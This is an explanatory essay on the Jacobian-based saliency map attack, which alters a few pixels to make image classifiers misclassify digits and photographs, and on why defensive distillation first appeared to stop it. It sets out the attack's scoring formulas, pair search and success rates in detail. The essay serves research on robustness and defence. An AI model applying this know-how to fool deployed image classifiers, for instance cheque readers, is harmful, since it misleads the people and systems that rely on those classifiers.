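# Saliency-map adversarial attacks and defensive distillation

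## Classifiers, softmax and adversarial examples

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a small number of an input's features to make a neural network misclassify it. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the attack and tested it on images of handwritten digits. In the same month, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, a way of training a network to make such attacks fail. By the summer of 2016, a small change to the attack had defeated the defence. Both the defence's early success and its later failure depend on the softmax, the formula that converts a classifier's scores into probabilities.

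### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features. For a greyscale image, the features are the brightness values of the pixels, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1.

A neural network processes the features in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results, most often one that replaces every negative number with zero. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for many examples and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. The attacks in this history all take place after training, when the weights and biases are fixed, and the attacker changes only the input.

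Just before its final step the network has computed one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an input x, or z₁, z₂ and so on for the separate classes. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax turns the logits into the outputs F:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₗ exp(zₗ / T)

The denominator sums over all the classes, so the outputs add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1. People therefore read them as probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the largest output.

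T is the temperature, a positive number that is 1 in ordinary classifiers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) raised it while training a small network to imitate a large one, a technique they named distillation. Suppose a network classifies pictures as cats, dogs or ships, and its logits for one picture are 10, 4 and 2.

| Temperature | Cat (logit 10) | Dog (logit 4) | Ship (logit 2) |
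|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.9972 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| T = 10 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| T = 100 | 0.349 | 0.329 | 0.322 |

Cat has the highest probability at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order. As T grows, its lead shrinks and the probabilities approach an even split, here one third each. As T falls towards zero, the probability of cat approaches 1.

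Hinton and colleagues wanted the flatter version because the probabilities of the losing classes carry information that is almost hidden at T = 1. In their example, one handwritten 2 has a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while for another 2 the reverse is true. The ratio of these probabilities shows which 2s look like 3s, but both are so close to zero that they hardly affect the small network's training unless the temperature is raised.

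The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 50 to all three scores would leave the table unchanged. Multiplying the logits and the temperature by the same factor also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 100, 40 and 20 at T = 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 10, 4 and 2 at T = 1. If the larger logits are used at T = 1 instead, the probability of "dog" drops to about 9 × 10⁻²⁷.

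### The softmax derivative

To choose which pixels to alter, an attacker needs to know how each output responds to each pixel. The derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂x measures this, where x is now the value of a single feature. If the derivative is 0.5, then brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the probability of class i by about 0.005. Training uses backpropagation to compute how the error depends on each weight, and the same procedure can compute derivatives with respect to the input. Papernot and colleagues write in their paper on the attack that earlier attacks had already used the training gradients to update the input instead of the weights.

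Applying the quotient rule to the softmax, and then writing the exponentials as probabilities again, gives

∂Fᵢ/∂x = (Fᵢ / T) · (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σₗ Fₗ ∂zₗ/∂x)

The sum inside the brackets is the average rate at which the logits rise, weighted by each class's probability. So a pixel raises the probability of class i only if it raises that class's logit faster than this average. A pixel that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

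When one class has nearly all the probability, every derivative of the output shrinks, even if the pixel strongly affects the logits. For the other classes, Fᵢ is close to zero, and it multiplies the rest of the formula. For the dominant class, Fᵢ is close to 1, but the average in the brackets nearly equals that class's own rate of change, so subtracting it leaves almost nothing.

Suppose that brightening one pixel of the cat picture raises the cat logit at a rate of 1 and the dog logit at a rate of 3, and lowers the ship logit at a rate of 1. The change clearly favours "dog", but at T = 1 the derivative of the dog probability is only about 0.005. With logits ten times larger and the same rates of change, the derivative is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is too small to be of much use to an attacker who looks only at the probabilities.

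Temperature enters this formula twice. Dividing by T reduces the derivative, but a higher T also flattens the probabilities, and for a confident network the flattening can increase the derivative by more than the division reduces it. In the cat example, the derivative for "dog" rises from 0.005 at T = 1 to 0.052 at T = 10. It is still 0.0065 at T = 100, and falls to 0.0007 at T = 1,000. Papernot and colleagues, who derived an equivalent expression in the distillation paper, therefore went too far in concluding that raising T while the logits stay fixed reduces the absolute value of every derivative.

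### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Some papers, including both of the 2015 papers by Papernot and colleagues, use the term "adversarial sample" instead. The alteration has to be small enough that a person would still give the original answer. Turning a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8 doesn't count, because 8 is then the correct answer. Formally, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an input x such that the network assigns x + δ to a wrong class.

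Nobody has a practical way to solve that problem exactly for a large network, since the function from pixels to classes is too irregular. Attacks are therefore approximations. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance from the original image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the attack may just have been poor. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that an attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, which may be useless if the attack is weak. Proving a lower bound is sounder but much harder.

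Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks have adversarial examples because they are close to linear. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m, then shifting each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels and a shift of 0.1, the increase is about 78 times m, although no single pixel has changed much, because the small changes add up. The argument also explains why linear classifiers with no hidden layers have adversarial examples.

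In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get the input classified as a particular wrong class, for instance to have a machine read a 1 on a cheque as a 9. A non-targeted attack accepts any wrong class, and is easier. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, because some digits are much closer to each other than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report three figures, for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. Success rates from papers that chose their targets differently are hard to compare.

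The terms have shifted a little since 2015. In the paper on the attack, Papernot and colleagues used "targeted misclassification" for producing any input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, even meaningless speckles, and "source/target misclassification" for altering a specific image so that the classifier assigns it to a specific class. In later papers, "targeted attack" generally means the second.

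Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, and can compute any derivative exactly. The saliency-map attack assumes this access but does not need the training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and Wagner argue that white-box access is a realistic assumption because a black-box attacker can train a substitute network on the target's outputs and attack the substitute, and the resulting examples often fool the target as well.

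### Measuring the size of a change

Three definitions of a "small" change were in common use. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ between the original and the altered input, regardless of how much they differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature.

The three distances can rank the same two alterations in opposite order. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning ten black pixels fully white gives an L0 distance of 10, an L2 distance of about 3.2 and an L-infinity distance of 1, the maximum possible. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 instead gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. The first alteration leaves a few bright specks, while the second leaves a faint haze over the whole image. Which of them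 a person would notice less depends on the picture, and Carlini and Wagner decline to call any of the three distances the right one. The saliency-map attack aims for a small L0 distance, so its alterations look like the specks.

The main alternative in 2015 was the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes how the network's training error depends on each pixel and keeps only the signs. It then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ error). The method is very fast because it takes a single step. It keeps the L-infinity distance small but does not look for the smallest change that would work.

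### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most of the experiments on the attack and the defence used one of two small collections of images. The older, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 features. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe assembling 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Employees of the US Census Bureau wrote half of the digits, and high-school students, whose writing proved harder to read, wrote the other half.

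MNIST was an easy task well before 2015. LeCun and colleagues list error rates from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks in 2012. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is either ink or no ink, so people can still read a digit after quite large changes in brightness. An ε of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, therefore counts as a fair attack. On photographs, the same group needed an ε of only 0.007 to change a network's classification.

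CIFAR-10 images are somewhat closer to ordinary photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 of them for training, spread evenly over ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. His early baseline, a convolutional network (the usual type for images), had a test error of 18%, or 11% when he added altered copies of the images to the training set.

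The L0 distance between colour images can count either changed pixels or changed colour values. Each pixel has separate red, green and blue values, so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 features. Carlini and Wagner normally count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed. If an attack treats the three values as independent features, the count can differ for the same altered image, so a count of changes on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

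Neither dataset is much use any longer for measuring the state of image recognition. By 2021 the best published error on CIFAR-10 was around 0.5%, and the 2015 and 2016 results on both datasets are now useful only for understanding attacks and defences. Robustness research still uses CIFAR-10, however. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes 98 models from a public leaderboard for resistance to L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and another 20 for L2 changes of up to 0.5.

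## How the saliency-map attack chooses input features, 2015

An attacker who wants to alter as few pixels as possible cannot try every combination, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 of them. Papernot and colleagues therefore designed the saliency-map attack as a greedy search. At each step, the attack computes how each class score responds to each pixel, combines these numbers into a rating for every available change, and makes the change with the highest rating. It then repeats the process on the altered image until the network assigns the image to the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

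### The forward derivative

Papernot and colleagues first worked through the idea on a network small enough to plot, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They trained the network on 1,000 examples of logical AND, whose answer is 1 only if both inputs are 1. To get the correct answer for inputs between 0 and 1, they rounded each input to the nearest whole number, so the answer for (0.7, 0.3) is 0.

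For the input (1, 0.37), the network's output is 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. For (1, 0.43), the output is 0.95, which rounds to 1, although the correct answer is still 0. A shift of 0.06 in one input therefore creates an adversarial example. (Papernot and colleagues give the shift as 0.05, apparently by mistake.) Between the two points, the output rises at an average rate of 14 per unit of the second input. A plot of the derivative over all possible inputs has a sharp ridge there, where the network switches between answers, and is nearly zero wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker who can compute the derivative can therefore find where a small change will have a large effect without testing one input after another.

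The forward derivative of a classifier is a table called the Jacobian matrix. It has one entry for each combination of a feature and a class, or 7,840 entries for an MNIST classifier. The entry for feature i and class j is ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score of class j changes as feature i increases. The formula here uses Z because Papernot and colleagues differentiated the logits in their experiments, although they wrote their formulas with the output F.

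To find these entries, the attacker follows one feature at a time through the network. Let Hₖ be the outputs of layer k, Wₖ its weights, bₖ its biases and f its activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies. Then Hₖ = f(Wₖ·Hₖ₋₁ + bₖ), and the chain rule gives

∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(Wₖ·Hₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ · ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

where × multiplies neuron by neuron. The calculation starts at the input layer, where the derivative is 1 for feature i itself and 0 for every other feature. At each layer, the feature's effect on a neuron is the sum of its effects on the neurons one layer back, weighted by the connections between them, and then multiplied by the slope of the activation function at its current value. If that slope is zero, no effect passes through the neuron. The logits have no activation function, so the last step multiplies by the weights alone. A white-box attacker knows every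 quantity in the formula.

The forward derivative describes how the class scores change with the input, whereas ordinary training differentiates the error, a single number that depends on the correct label. Papernot and colleagues carried the derivatives forward from the input, as in the formula, but an attacker can get the same values by running backpropagation once per class, which takes ten passes for MNIST. The method works on any network that has differentiable activation functions and no loops. It would need adapting for recurrent networks, which contain loops.

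### From derivatives to a saliency map

Researchers had already used saliency maps as a way of displaying which pixels influence a classification most. Papernot and colleagues turned the display into a rating for attackers. Suppose that the target class is t and the attacker intends to increase a pixel. Its rating in the adversarial saliency map is

S(i) = 0 if ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

S(i) = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise.

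The first line excludes any pixel that would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the other classes. The second line multiplies how fast a pixel raises the target's score by how fast it lowers the others' combined score, which favours pixels that do both moderately well. A pixel with rates of 4 and 4 gets a rating of 16, while one with rates of 10 and 1 gets 10.

An attacker who wants to darken pixels can use a version of the saliency map with both sign conditions reversed. The attacker then chooses pixels with a negative derivative for the target class, because lowering them raises the target's score, and a positive sum of derivatives for the other classes.

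The map sums the derivatives of all the non-target classes without regard to which of them matters. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first class, 0.49 to the target, 0.01 to a third class and zero to the rest. The attacker only needs the target to overtake the first class, but the map gives the same weight to classes whose probability is already zero and can't fall further. A pixel that would make the attack succeed can therefore get a rating of zero because it also raises the scores of several irrelevant classes.

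### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

Few single pixels pass both sign tests. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, trace the problem mainly to the sum over the other classes, which often has the wrong sign. The attack therefore rates pairs of pixels, so that one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. For pixels p and q,

α = ∂Zₜ/∂xₚ + ∂Zₜ/∂x_q

β = Σⱼ≠ₜ (∂Zⱼ/∂xₚ + ∂Zⱼ/∂x_q)

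Here α is the pair's summed effect on the target class and β is its summed effect on all the other classes. When the attacker is increasing pixels, a pair qualifies only if α > 0 and β < 0, and its score is −αβ. Papernot and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two pixels that both fail on their own:

| Pixels changed | α (target class) | β (other classes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 5 | 0.1 | Rejected, because β is positive |
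| Second only | −0.5 | −6 | Rejected, because α is negative |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | Accepted, with a score of 26.55 |

The first pixel is an excellent choice except that changing it slightly raises the outputs for the other classes, and the single-pixel map would discard it for that reason alone. Pixels in larger groups could compensate for one another even more, but the number of groups grows very quickly with their size. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 80 million groups of three.

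### One run of the attack

With these definitions, a run on an MNIST image goes as follows.

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Compute α and β for every pair of pixels still in the search, and set aside the pairs that fail either sign condition.
3. Take the pair with the largest −αβ and change both pixels by a fixed amount θ.
4. Remove either pixel from the search if it has reached 0 or 1, the ends of the brightness scale.
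5. Stop if the network now assigns the target class, if the number of steps has reached its maximum, or if no pixels are left in the search. Otherwise go back to step 1.

In the main experiments the step size θ was +1. Since brightness runs from 0 to 1, a single step turns any pixel fully white, and the attack then removes that pixel from the search. Papernot and colleagues chose this value because smaller steps made the attack alter more pixels. The best step size depends on how one measures the size of a change. Wiyatno and Xu tested a variant that used steps of 0.1 and limited the change to any pixel to 0.5. On MNIST the average number of altered pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, but the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

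The maximum number of steps depends on Υ, the largest percentage of pixels that the attacker may change. Each step uses up two of the image's 784 pixels, so the maximum is 784·Υ/200, rounded down. At 14.5%, the value in the main experiments, the attack could take at most 56 steps and change 112 pixels, which made the effective limit 14.29%.

The 2015 pseudocode starts with every pixel in the search, including any that are already white and cannot be increased, whereas Combey and colleagues exclude these from the start. It also has no rule for a step at which no pair of pixels meets the sign conditions. Wiyatno and Xu's version stops in that case.

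### The cost of the pair search

Computing the derivatives takes little work. The α and β for a pair are each the sum of two single-pixel values, so the attack needs only two totals for each pixel, and one forward derivative per step supplies them all. Most of the computation goes into combining these totals for every pair. M features form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples this work.

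Searching pairs of pixels is manageable on MNIST. A run that uses all 56 steps rates about 15 million pairs. Papernot and colleagues produced each adversarial example in less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which gives 4.7 million pairs per step, about 15 times as many as an MNIST image.

Searching over pairs of input values takes too much computation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner tried to run the attack on a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. That makes 36 billion pairs, and they estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations (about 69 billion). They had already made a public implementation of the attack 50 times faster. When they rated single pixels instead of pairs, the success rate fell so sharply that they recorded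 the attack as always failing on ImageNet.

Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, a web tool for demonstrating adversarial examples, speed up the search by ranking the pixels by their effect on the target class alone, keeping the top k, and considering only pairs that contain at least one of these. With a 15% cap on distortion, keeping the top 15% of pixels gave a success rate of 81.6% on MNIST, against 82.4% for the full search, and cut the average time from 0.75 to 0.47 seconds. Their pseudocode uses the sign conditions of the decreasing map, so these rates may not be comparable with those for brightening pixels. The faster search would not have made the attack feasible on ImageNet unless k stayed small as the images grew, because keeping 15% of the values in a 299 by 299 photograph still leaves more than 10 billion pairs.

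### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network modelled on LeNet, an early design for reading digits. The network classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first took one image of each digit and tried to turn it into each of the nine other digits, with no limit on distortion. All 90 attempts succeeded, both when brightening pixels and when darkening them. The brightening version changed between 2 and 108 pixels per attempt.

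They also ran the attack on a completely black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the white pixels it added formed a recognisable digit, which they took as a sign that the saliency map finds the features that matter for a class. Carlini and Wagner later repeated the test with stronger attacks, and none of the resulting images was recognisable as a digit. Evidently an image did not have to look like a digit for the network to classify it as one, so the shapes reflect the greedy search as much as the network.

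In the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test portions of MNIST and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With the 14.5% cap, 97.10% of the attempts reached the target class. The rate barely differed between the three portions, so it made little difference whether the network had trained on an image. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784. The researchers chose the cap after measuring how the success rate grew with it and finding little further gain from larger values.

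Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels takes away information the network needs to classify the image. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attack can darken only the strokes of the digit. This leaves it far fewer pixels to work with and no way to draw anything new. If the code followed the pseudocode, the attack may also have wasted steps on background pixels that were already black.

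Test images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that the difficult pairs of starting and target digits needed more changes to leave the original class, but about the same number to reach the target after that. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some digits, which explains the differences between starting digits better than those between targets. For the targets, it probably matters more that this version of the attack can only add white, so it can add strokes to make a 1 look like an 8 but cannot remove them to make an 8 look like a 1.

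To put a number on the difficulty of each combination, they varied the cap over nine values from 0.3% to 38.3% and plotted the average distortion against the success rate. The area under the resulting curve, which they call the hardness, is large when an attacker has to change many pixels to succeed often. This measure is available only after thousands of attacks, so they also proposed a prediction for a single image, the adversarial distance:

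A(x, t) = 1 − (number of features with a positive rating in the first saliency map) / M

If few changes to an image initially look useful, its distance is close to 1 and it should be hard to push into class t. The distances for the 90 combinations, averaged over 1,000 images, formed a pattern similar to the measured hardness. Papernot and colleagues then suggested measuring a whole network's robustness by the smallest distance over a large set of images and targets.

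The 97% success rate depends on the network as well as the attack. Combey and colleagues trained a network of the same general design to 99.49% test accuracy and ran the original attack on it with the same cap. The attack succeeded in only 87.34% of attempts, with an average of 44.6 pixels changed. On a second network, whose accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower at 98.94%, it succeeded in 96.7% of attempts.

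Training the network on adversarial examples produced by the attack had an effect of similar size. Papernot and colleagues reported that after they added 18,000 such examples to the training images, the success rate of a new attack fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%. When Combey and colleagues added 20,000 examples, the success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%. Their improved attack still succeeded against that retrained network in 85.08% of attempts.

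### What people saw, and the 112-pixel limit

An altered digit counts as an adversarial example only if people still read it correctly. Papernot and colleagues checked whether people could, using Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed each participant three images and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. They reported 349 participants, but their three groups add up to 461, so some people may have taken part more than once.

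The first group, of 74 people, saw unaltered images and named 95.3% of the digits correctly. A second group of 184 saw 1,707 images with varying numbers of whitened pixels. Up to a distortion of 14.29%, they recognised 95% of the images as digits and named 90% correctly. Beyond that point, the share of correct answers dropped to 71%. The last group, of 203 people, saw images in which the size of the change to each pixel varied. They did as well as the first group when the change stayed between −0.7 and +0.7. When pixels went fully white or fully black, they did slightly worse, at around 90%.

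The threshold of 14.29% is exactly 112 pixels, the most that the attack could change under its cap. The study therefore supports the claim that the great majority of the attack's successes remain readable, but not Papernot and colleagues' further claim that people cannot perceive the alteration, because nobody asked the participants whether an image looked tampered with. Even 32 white specks on a black background are easy to see. A program can also detect them easily. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the adversarial images than in the originals, though they saw no reason to expect this to hold for other kinds of data.

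In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues reused a limit of 112 changed features from an earlier experiment. They stopped every attack that exceeded it, on the grounds that people or automatic checks would notice larger changes. They applied the same limit to CIFAR-10, where it amounts to 3.6% of the 3,072 colour values, although the participants in the human study had seen only handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the attack with the same limit in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Success rates from this line of work therefore count only attacks that reached their target within 112 changes.

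### What the greedy search can miss

Papernot and colleagues describe their method as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". Once the attack has turned a pixel white, it never turns it back, even if later changes make that pixel useless, so an early mistake permanently uses up part of the limit. Wiyatno and Xu's variant can raise some pixels and lower others in the same run, but it records past changes to stop pixels from moving back and forth, so it does not reconsider its choices either.

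The ratings can also be wrong when the attack picks a pixel, because a derivative gives the slope at the pixel's current value, while the attack moves the pixel all the way to 1. In the AND network, for example, the derivative at (1, 0) is close to zero, so a saliency map would give the second input a low rating. But raising that input to 0.43 flips the network's answer, and this changes only one feature, just as it did from (1, 0.37). If the attacker counts only how many features change, not how far each one moves, the two starting points are equally vulnerable.

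*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measures how well the derivative predicts the effect of changing a pixel in modern CIFAR-10 networks. For a greyscale pixel, the prediction can be off by up to λ/2, where λ bounds how fast the derivative can change across the pixel's range. For a colour pixel, the error can be three times as large. On nine networks from a public robustness leaderboard, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On an ordinarily trained network, it was slightly negative. Recent attacks of this kind hold the number of changed pixels fixed, swap some for others, and often keep a swap only if the network's output shows an actual improvement. The 2015 attack keeps every pair of pixels it picks, whether or not the change helped.

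Always finding the smallest set of pixels would take far more computation. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved that finding the fewest features that must change to alter a network's answer is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The 2015 attack only loosely approximated this minimum. On MNIST, with random targets and no limit on the number of changes, it altered 56 pixels on average, while an attack that Carlini and Wagner published the following year altered 16.

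Combey and colleagues give direct evidence of what the original scoring rule overlooks. They changed only that rule and kept the greedy loop, the pixel pairs and the limit of 56 steps. One new rule weights each of the other classes by its current probability, so that irrelevant classes have less influence on the score. Another also multiplies each derivative by how much the pixel's value can still increase, since a pixel already at 0.9 has little room to increase.

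| Scoring rule | MNIST success | MNIST pixels changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted by class probability | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Weighted, with room to rise | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

The averages cover only successful attempts. The new rules changed fewer pixels on average even though their successes included harder cases. On MNIST, the original rule failed in 12.66% of attempts and the best new rule in 1.32%. So in about nine out of ten of the original attack's failures, changing at most 112 pixels could have produced an adversarial example, but the search did not find it.

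The adversarial distance has the same weakness because it is calculated from the attack's own ratings. If a network's derivatives are so small that the computer rounds them all to zero, no feature gets a positive rating and the distance takes its maximum value of 1. This value indicates maximum robustness, no matter how many adversarial examples the network has.

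## Whether the attack measures logits or probabilities

An attacker can compute the sign conditions and the score −αβ from the derivatives of either the logits or the probabilities, and the two choices often lead to different pixels. Papernot and colleagues printed their formulas with the softmax output F but differentiated the logits in their code, which is the logit version of the attack. In the probability version, the attacker differentiates F, following the formulas as printed.

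### Two versions under one name

In the 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues explained why they used logits. They wrote that the step that forces the outputs to add up to 1 introduces "extreme variations", which lead to extreme derivative values. The derivatives then carry less information about how the neurons respond to each pixel, and the saliency map becomes less accurate. Papernot and colleagues also reported better results with logits but gave no figures for the comparison.

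Their network was confident enough for this to be a concern. For three sample digits, they list a probability of 0.99 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others, after rounding everything below 10⁻⁶ to zero. But small probabilities alone do not change the ranking of the pixels. The softmax derivative contains the target's probability Fₜ as a factor, which is the same for every pixel. If Fₜ is a millionth, all the derivatives of the target probability shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same, as long as the computer can still represent them. Training at a high temperature makes them too small to represent.

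In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues do not mention changing the version of the attack. They say they implemented it "as detailed in" the earlier paper, and that the attacker starts from the Jacobian of the network's output. A reader who followed the reference would have found the logit version. Other parts of the distillation paper suggest that the attack used probabilities. The analysis differentiates the softmax, and after distillation at T = 100, the reported average derivatives are below 10⁻⁴⁰ for most CIFAR-10 test images. Derivatives of logits are normally much larger.

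When Carlini and Wagner asked, Papernot and colleagues told them privately that their attack on distilled networks used the softmax output. Carlini and Wagner report this in a footnote to their July 2016 paper, but the main text still describes the logit version and attributes the attack's failure to a weakness of that version. Their longer paper of August 2016 names the two versions separately, JSMA-Z for logits and JSMA-F for probabilities, and explains why each fails.

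Later papers disagree about which version came first. Combey and colleagues treat the logit version as the original and repeat the reason given in 2015, whereas Wiyatno and Xu treat the probability version as the original and credit the logit version to Carlini and Wagner. Wiyatno and Xu's labels are also confusing because the plus or minus sign shows whether the attack brightens or darkens pixels. Their "JSMA-F" darkens pixels, and the attack that Carlini and Wagner call JSMA-F is listed in Wiyatno and Xu's tables as "JSMA+F".

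General descriptions of the attack are often no clearer. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) says that the attack uses the Jacobian of the logits, but then describes a pixel's rating as its effect on the predicted probability. The manual for CleverHans, a software library that many researchers used to run standard attacks, refers only to "the Jacobian of the model", which leaves the choice open (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*). It asks researchers to report the library's version number and all the attack's settings so that others can compare results, but they could do this without saying which layer the derivatives came from.

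### With probabilities, the two conditions become one

The choice of layer changes the mathematics of the saliency map. The probabilities of all the classes add up to 1 for every possible image:

F₁ + F₂ + … = 1

The right-hand side never changes, so if the attacker differentiates both sides with respect to any pixel, the derivatives must add up to zero:

∂F₁/∂x + ∂F₂/∂x + … = 0

In the probability version, α and β together cover every class for a pair of pixels, and the probabilities always sum to 1, so β = −α. The condition β < 0 is then equivalent to α > 0, and the score −αβ becomes α². Since α must be positive, the pair with the largest α² also has the largest α. The attack therefore picks the pair that raises the target's probability fastest, and the rest of the formula is redundant.

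Logits, unlike probabilities, do not have to sum to one, so they can all rise or all fall together. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that an increase in the target class's logit does not imply a decrease in the others, so the attack has to check both conditions.

The identity also removes the need to search through pairs. A pair's α is the sum of two single-pixel derivatives, so the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives for the target. An attacker can find them by running backpropagation once, for the target class alone, and sorting the results. The argument that one pixel can make up for a flaw in the other applies only to logits. In the 2015 illustration, the first pixel's values of 5 and 0.1 cannot come from probabilities because they do not add up to zero. Wiyatno and Xu's reason for using pairs does not fit their formulas either, because they write their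 map with probabilities, where the sum over the other classes can have the wrong sign only if the target's derivative does too.

Carlini and Wagner recorded both versions as always failing on ImageNet because the pair search required too much computation. This is an obstacle only for the logit version, since the probability version could have chosen the same pixels by sorting the single-pixel derivatives. Its recorded failure is therefore no evidence of how well it would have worked on ImageNet.

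### The logit version gives every class equal weight

Carlini and Wagner found that the logit version wrongly treats all changes in the logits as equally important, however little they affect the probabilities. Suppose the largest logit is 10, the runner-up is 5 and the smallest is −100. If the smallest rises to −90, the probability of its class goes from about 10⁻⁴⁸ to about 10⁻⁴⁴, which makes no practical difference. If the largest instead falls to 0, the probability of its class drops from 0.99 to less than 0.01. These two changes count the same in β because each logit changed by 10.

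In one of Carlini and Wagner's examples, a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, so the logit version of the attack does not select that pixel. They find it perhaps surprising that this version works even on ordinary networks.

A network with three classes is enough to show the effect. Suppose an image's logits are 4 for the true class, 2 for the target and −6 for an unlikely class. The probabilities are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.00004. For simplicity, the attacker changes one pixel at a time, and the derivatives stay constant over each step.

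| Pixel | Change in the logits (true, target, unlikely) | α and β from logits | Logit version | Derivative of target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, +2, +3 | 2 and +2 | Rejected | 0.315 |
| B | −1, +1, −1 | 1 and −2 | Score of 2 | 0.210 |
| C | +2, +1, −5 | 1 and −3 | Score of 3 | −0.105 |

If only A and B are available, the logit version rejects A because β is positive, and chooses B. The probability version chooses A, whose derivative for the target is 1.5 times as large as B's. A is the better choice. It changes the logits to 3, 4 and −3, which makes the target the predicted class after one step, with a probability of 0.73. B leaves the true class and the target tied at 3. The logit version rejected A only because A raises the unlikely class's logit from −6 to −3, where that class's probability is still below 0.001.

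The logit version can also make the opposite error, as pixel C shows. This pixel passes both conditions and gets the highest score of the three, yet it makes the target less likely. The true class's logit gains 2 while the target's gains only 1, but in the sum, the large drop in the unlikely class's logit outweighs the true class's gain.

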